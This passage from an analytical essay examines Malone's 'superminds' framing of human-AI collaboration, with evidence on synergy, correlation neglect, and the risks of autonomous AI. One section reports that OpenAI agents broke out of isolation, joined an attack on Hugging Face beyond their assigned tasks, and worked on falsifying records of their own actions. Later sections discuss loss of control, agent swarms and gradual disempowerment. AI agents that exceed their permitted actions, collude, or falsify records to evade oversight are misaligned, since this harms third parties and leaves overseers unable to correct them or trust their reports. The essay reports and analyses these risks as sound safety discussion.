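The main challenge to the 2024 result comes from a team led by Julian Berger and Stefan Herzog of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (revised August 2026), they re-examined all 74 studies and argued that most gave people little chance to learn how to use the AI. A typical participant completed 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave feedback on outcomes.

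Synergy averaged 0.30 in experiments that provided both AI explanations and feedback, and –0.31 in those that provided explanations alone. This could account for the 2024 finding that explanations made no significant difference overall. Explanations may help only people who can check whether the AI was right.

The positive figure is much less certain than the negative one. It rests on 24 effect sizes, and its 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) runs from –0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. The interval for explanations without feedback runs from –0.48 to –0.11. Berger and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational, since none of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants.

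They also looked at three datasets that recorded each trial and found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This learning would reduce the losses from collaboration, but synergy also depends on knowing when to overrule the AI.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can blame a poor decision on human bias only if the study gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response. If a study asks people whether to take an umbrella but doesn't explain how it will score carrying one unnecessarily against getting soaked, participants will guess at the goal, and their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to bias. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to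 find flaws in human judgment, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

According to Berger and colleagues, the 2024 meta-analysis includes some of the studies that Hullman and her co-authors criticise. The criticism does not change the scores, because the combinations in those experiments still did worse than the AI. But it weakens one explanation for the scores, that people are inherently bad at knowing when to trust a machine, because some participants may have lacked the information they needed.

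### How advice can lower accuracy

In November 2026, a group based mainly at MIT published a mathematical model of another possible cause, which economists call correlation neglect. This is the mistake of treating judgments based on the same evidence as if they were independent. A person and an AI often rely on the same evidence, as Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who may take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a diagnosis. If the same shadow on the scan misled both of them, their agreement doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

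In the model, a person chooses between two answers. The person's evidence is a number, *h*, which is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The AI's evidence is a similar number, *a*. A person who ignores any overlap between their evidence and the AI's adds the numbers as *h* + *βa*, where *β* is their trust in the AI, and chooses the answer that matches the sign of the total. This counts the shared evidence twice.

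If the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, *λ*, is greater than 1 – *β*/2, a sufficiently weak AI will make the person less accurate. For example, suppose a person who is right 76% of the time alone fully trusts an AI that is right 67% of the time (*β* = 1). With no overlap in evidence, the model predicts that they will be right about 80% of the time together. If the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence, the figure falls to about 75%, slightly worse than the person alone.

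A perfectly rational person would allow for the overlap and never lose accuracy by listening to the AI. Distrust can partly protect people who neglect the overlap, because they give less weight to the evidence they are double-counting. But it also leads them to give too little weight to good advice from a strong AI.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. People who worked with GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone reached 88%. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the combination and the AI alone both reached about 79%, with no statistically significant difference.

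Distrust was the bigger problem in this dataset. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight, and the estimated overlap was small (7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama). When people and GPT-4o disagreed, people followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time raised the combined accuracy to 87.7%, still just below GPT-4o alone. The same kind of rule did worse than real people when the AI was Llama, apparently because people could read its answers and judge the reasoning. The experiment supports the model's account of trust, but it doesn't test whether double-counting makes people worse than they would be alone, since people did better with either AI.

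Under this model, training AI to supply what people lack may help, even if it does not make the AI itself more accurate. Dividing the work could help in a similar way if it gives people and AI different evidence to examine.

### Designing a better collaboration

Malone thinks collaboration is still worth pursuing despite the averages. He told MIT Sloan that organisations need to redesign the whole process of working together, not just divide up sub-tasks. Supermind Ideator is one attempt at this. The program applies his group's design moves, whereas a general chatbot leaves people to think of their own questions.

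Heyman, Rick and colleagues (2024) tested the program in an experiment, reported in *How Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration Can Increase Creativity*. People who used it produced significantly more innovative ideas than people who used ChatGPT or worked alone. This is stronger evidence than the favourable opinions the group collected in 2023, and the comparison with ChatGPT suggests that how people work with a language model matters as well as whether they have access to one. But both comparison groups included people, so the result shows augmentation. Synergy would also require evidence that the program produces less innovative ideas when it runs through the moves without a user.

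### What the averages mean for superminds

The two meta-analyses count against the idea that combining people with AI automatically produces synergy. They do not refute Malone's third premise that people and computers can often do better when connected "in the right ways". That wording makes the premise hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed combination was connected in the wrong way. The premise needs a rule, stated in advance, for which combinations will succeed.

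The 2024 results suggest that gains from combining people and AI are likely where the person is better than the AI. This is awkward for Malone, because the number of such tasks should fall as AI improves. In their reply to the referees, he and his co-authors accepted that AI may outperform people on more and more tasks, but denied that this would end collaboration. Whether they are right about synergy depends on whether people still know or notice things that a generally better AI misses.

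Most of the experiments also paired one person with one AI system. All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 study came from laboratory or online settings, and its authors chose the individual person as their main unit of analysis. Such experiments cannot detect some of the ways a company or a market can gain or lose from AI. It can gain, for instance, if software brings together buyers and sellers who would never have met, or lose if everyone takes the same bad advice.

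A few researchers have begun to test larger groups. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players tried to guess a hidden word. They were scored on how close their guesses were in meaning and could see the best guess from earlier players. Groups that mixed people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI, and their guesses stayed diverse. Combining different AI systems reproduced only some of the benefit. Malone would predict this synergy, though a word game differs greatly from the work of a company. To test for synergy in a company, researchers would have to compare its performance with AI to that of similar companies without it, and to that of AI systems doing the same work without people.

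## Whether the framing underplays the risks of autonomous AI

One objection to describing AI as a new member of human groups is that it assumes people will stay in charge, which makes autonomous AI sound safer than it is. A person made the final decision in nearly all the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed in 2024. Autonomous AI removes that check because it pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The objection applies to premises that Malone shares with many other writers, and critics who raise it mostly do not single him out.

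### What Malone has said about danger

In MIT Sloan's undated interview *AI Expert Spotlight*, Malone said that people can use most powerful technologies, such as knives and nuclear power, for harm as well as good. He added that many also do unintended harm, as unsafe bridges, cars and drugs do, and he considered AI "no different" in this respect. He was less worried about AI perpetuating old harms, such as biased hiring, than about new and much bigger ones. His examples were robots that kill people and very large-scale deception, such as simulated videos of real people.

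Malone gave Asian Management Insights similar examples in 2024, this time in terms of superminds. Fake news can make a democracy more stupid by influencing its voters, and killer robots can change the balance of power between countries at war. Social media algorithms do harm because online communities interact with a market for advertising. Companies often design the algorithms to maximise advertising revenue instead of improving the experience of users, some of whom become addicted to their news feeds. He said there was no guarantee that computers would make things better, but he was optimistic about the long term.

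In most of these examples, someone uses AI to do harm or designs it with the wrong aim. Neither interview discusses AI that pursues aims nobody gave it. Malone's comparison with bridges is least helpful for this kind of risk, since an unsafe bridge may collapse but will not try to evade inspection. He made a less reassuring comparison in the MIT Sloan interview, calling today's AI a new "species" of intelligence that people must learn to live and work with.

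### Three views of what to fear

In *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society*, Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) divide the debate about AI into three perspectives. They cite Malone's 2018 book in describing one of these, the collective intelligence perspective.

| Perspective | Where true intelligence lies | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-centred | In mature, general AI systems | Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people |
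| Human-centred | In people and perhaps other living creatures | Technology whose designers overlook people's social nature |
| Collective intelligence | In groups of people and machines that work together over long periods | Problems across the whole system that are hard to oversee and control |

Someone who shares Malone's view of AI can still be very worried about it. They will look for danger in how people and machines interact, as well as in individual machines.

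Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, give an example of such a danger. A hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that carry on come home with a catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face similar pressures when they trade and compete with each other. Developers could train most agents to respect human values and still end up with a harmful group, because the agents that show restraint lose out to those that do not.

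Some specialists in catastrophic risk use a unit of analysis close to Malone's. To study how humanity might lose control or die out, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses AI systems together with the people who use them, the institutions that give them authority, the infrastructure that carries out their actions and the incentives that shape their use.

The collective intelligence perspective can also encourage complacency about control. Peeters and colleagues illustrate the perspective by quoting the technologist Joi Ito, who would design machines to be responsible parts of larger systems "instead of trying to control or design or even understand systems". Someone who took this advice literally might notice a system-wide problem and have no way to stop it.

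### Is human-level AI still many decades away?

Malone's framing is compatible with serious concern about AI, so his optimism must come from his premises. In 2018 and 2019 he said human-level AI was probably many decades away, and that until then people would supply the general intelligence machines lacked. Developments in 2026 make both claims much harder to defend.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also find fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and say that these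 abilities are getting harder to measure. AI agents also did most of the work on the meta-analysis that Malone and his co-authors published in October 2026.

Progress in this field matters for Malone's forecast because AI that speeds up AI research could bring human-level AI closer. It also weakens his claim about general intelligence, because leading a research project takes a much wider range of abilities than winning a quiz show, as Watson did. These abilities include choosing what to try and changing course when an attempt fails.

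Both premises could still be true, because Claude worked under supervision, AI research is only one kind of work, and six months is a short period from which to project a trend. But people planning for organisations or governments should no longer assume that human-level AI is many decades away.

In the MIT Sloan interview, Malone gave a more cautious version of his claim about what people contribute, saying only that AI is better than humans at some things and worse at others. This could stay true through a great deal of further progress in AI, since people need only be better at something. It is also less reassuring, because a person who notices what a machine misses can be useful to the group without being in charge of it.

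Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a different defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace the idea of a runaway superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its continuing influence on debate a scandal. They prefer to see AI as a social technology, and do not expect even artificial general intelligence to produce a bureaucracy that can do without people. If they are right, people will keep a place in organisations however soon such AI arrives, so Malone would not need his forecast.

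### Wanting to set the goals and being able to

Malone's premise that people will still want to set the goals and judge the results is very plausible, but people can want to control a machine and fail. Control requires that the machine pursue the goal it was given, and that people be able to notice and intervene if it does not.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents formed what Axios calls a "sprawling hierarchy" (*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026), and some worked on ways to falsify the records of their own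 actions.

OpenAI wanted to set these agents' goals and judge their results, but had trouble doing both. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary jobs would misbehave, but it does show that wanting control over agents isn't enough to secure it. Judging what had happened was difficult because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

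People could also lose control without any machine disobeying them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that human influence may shrink if people come to depend on AI systems and lose any practical way to contest or replace them. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run its admissions, staffing and supplies for ten years. The system still follows the goals the director sets, but the staff who knew how to do this work have left, so the director cannot switch it off if its results get worse. Testing Malone's premise would therefore mean asking both who set the goals and what the director could do about a bad result.

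### When a group no longer needs its people

Malone wants people to judge AI by what it does for groups. Two arguments about groups lead to a much darker view than his.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford and Malone's former doctoral student, worries that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to choose automation over augmentation. *The Turing Trap* (2022) contrasts AI that imitates people with AI that augments them by making new abilities, products and services possible. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the technology. If AI augments workers instead, they keep the power to insist on a share of what they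 help create. He would change the incentives rather than slow the technology down.

Malone and Brynjolfsson both prefer AI that works with people, but Brynjolfsson gives a reason why companies may not choose it. The negative average synergy in the meta-analyses adds to his concern. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, people did better with AI than without it, but the AI did best alone. An employer seeing those results would have a reason to remove the person, who costs money and lowers accuracy. Human augmentation, in the sense used in the meta-analyses, therefore does not protect anyone's job, though human-AI synergy would give an employer a better reason to keep people.

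*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague, insufficiently tested and poorly supported by economic history. The criticism has some force, since the same translation software can help a shopkeeper serve foreign customers and replace a translator. But the worry about bargaining power remains, and the paper partly supports it. It attributes the problem to an economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation, and argues that talk of a "Turing trap" hides the possibility of democratic control over the technology.

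Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from workers to society as a whole. They hold that people influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting, and also implicitly, because institutions serve people partly out of need for their participation. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, and people may also find it harder to make their votes count.

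People could lose their influence over the economy and the state without hostile AI or any single breakthrough, if companies and ministries each replaced people with AI for sensible reasons of their own. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe. They believe preventing it would take a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination.

Malone's definitions make this kind of loss easy to miss. A company of 100 people might replace them with AI one at a time and get better at achieving its goals each time. Malone defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so the company becomes a more intelligent supermind at every step. It is still a supermind when the last person leaves, because he allows for groups with no human members. The definition doesn't specify whom the company should serve. Malone hopes that a global supermind will make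 choices that are "not only smart, but also wise", but his definition of intelligence doesn't include wisdom.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which it argues is highly unlikely because technology develops within a society. Voters might demand new laws, for example, or workers might strike. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But the objection holds only while people have enough influence to interrupt the process, and a strike has little effect on a company that no longer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's influence to fade.

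### What Malone's framework can answer

Malone could reply that his ecosystem category already covers struggles for power. He told Asian Management Insights that companies, governments, voters and communities often compete for power in this way. Gradual disempowerment would then be a shift of power within an ecosystem, away from voters and workers. This reply is consistent with his premise that people and computers can do better together when connected in the right ways, because he can count a group that pushes its people aside as badly connected. But it doesn't support his premise about goals. The powerful get what they want in an ecosystem, so people will set the goals only as long as they have the power to do so.

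Malone could also point out that he expected general AI to be a society of parts. Some recent evidence supports this. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models produced something like a debate between different points of view without being trained to. By strengthening this debate, the researchers showed that it helped to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues also cite the 2010 study by Woolley, Malone and others in arguing that intelligence has always depended on interaction between different perspectives.

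If general AI is a society of parts, Malone's framework would still apply to it and would no longer depend on human-level AI being decades away. But his premise that people supply something the machines lack could still be wrong, because such a society might have no human parts.

A society of machines is not necessarily safer than a single machine. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) describes research showing that a group of simple agents following simple rules, such as a swarm of bees, can be mathematically equivalent to one large agent that learns in many environments at once. A group of AI agents might therefore act much like the single powerful mind that people with a technology-centred perspective fear.

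The most promising reply treats the whole society of people and agents as something to govern. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. If so, people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" a network of agents and people.

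In their earlier paper, Evans and colleagues explain how this might work. Developers now align models largely through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Some AI systems would also check others. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

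This approach does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. It could also rescue Malone's premise about goals by replacing a prediction about what people will want with a plan for keeping them in control. The plan has two weaknesses. First, the checking agents must stay independent of those they check, but OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate although they were meant to be isolated. Second, Evans and colleagues want humans to remain in the loop, but they also say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform its role. By that reasoning, a capable machine could take over setting goals.

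In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026), who advises organisations on AI governance, accepts that a person or a machine can fill a role equally well if only performance matters, but not if accountability matters too. He argues that a named person must own the whole system, including how its models and tools fit together. He suggests that leaders ask whether they can name that person, and who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration.
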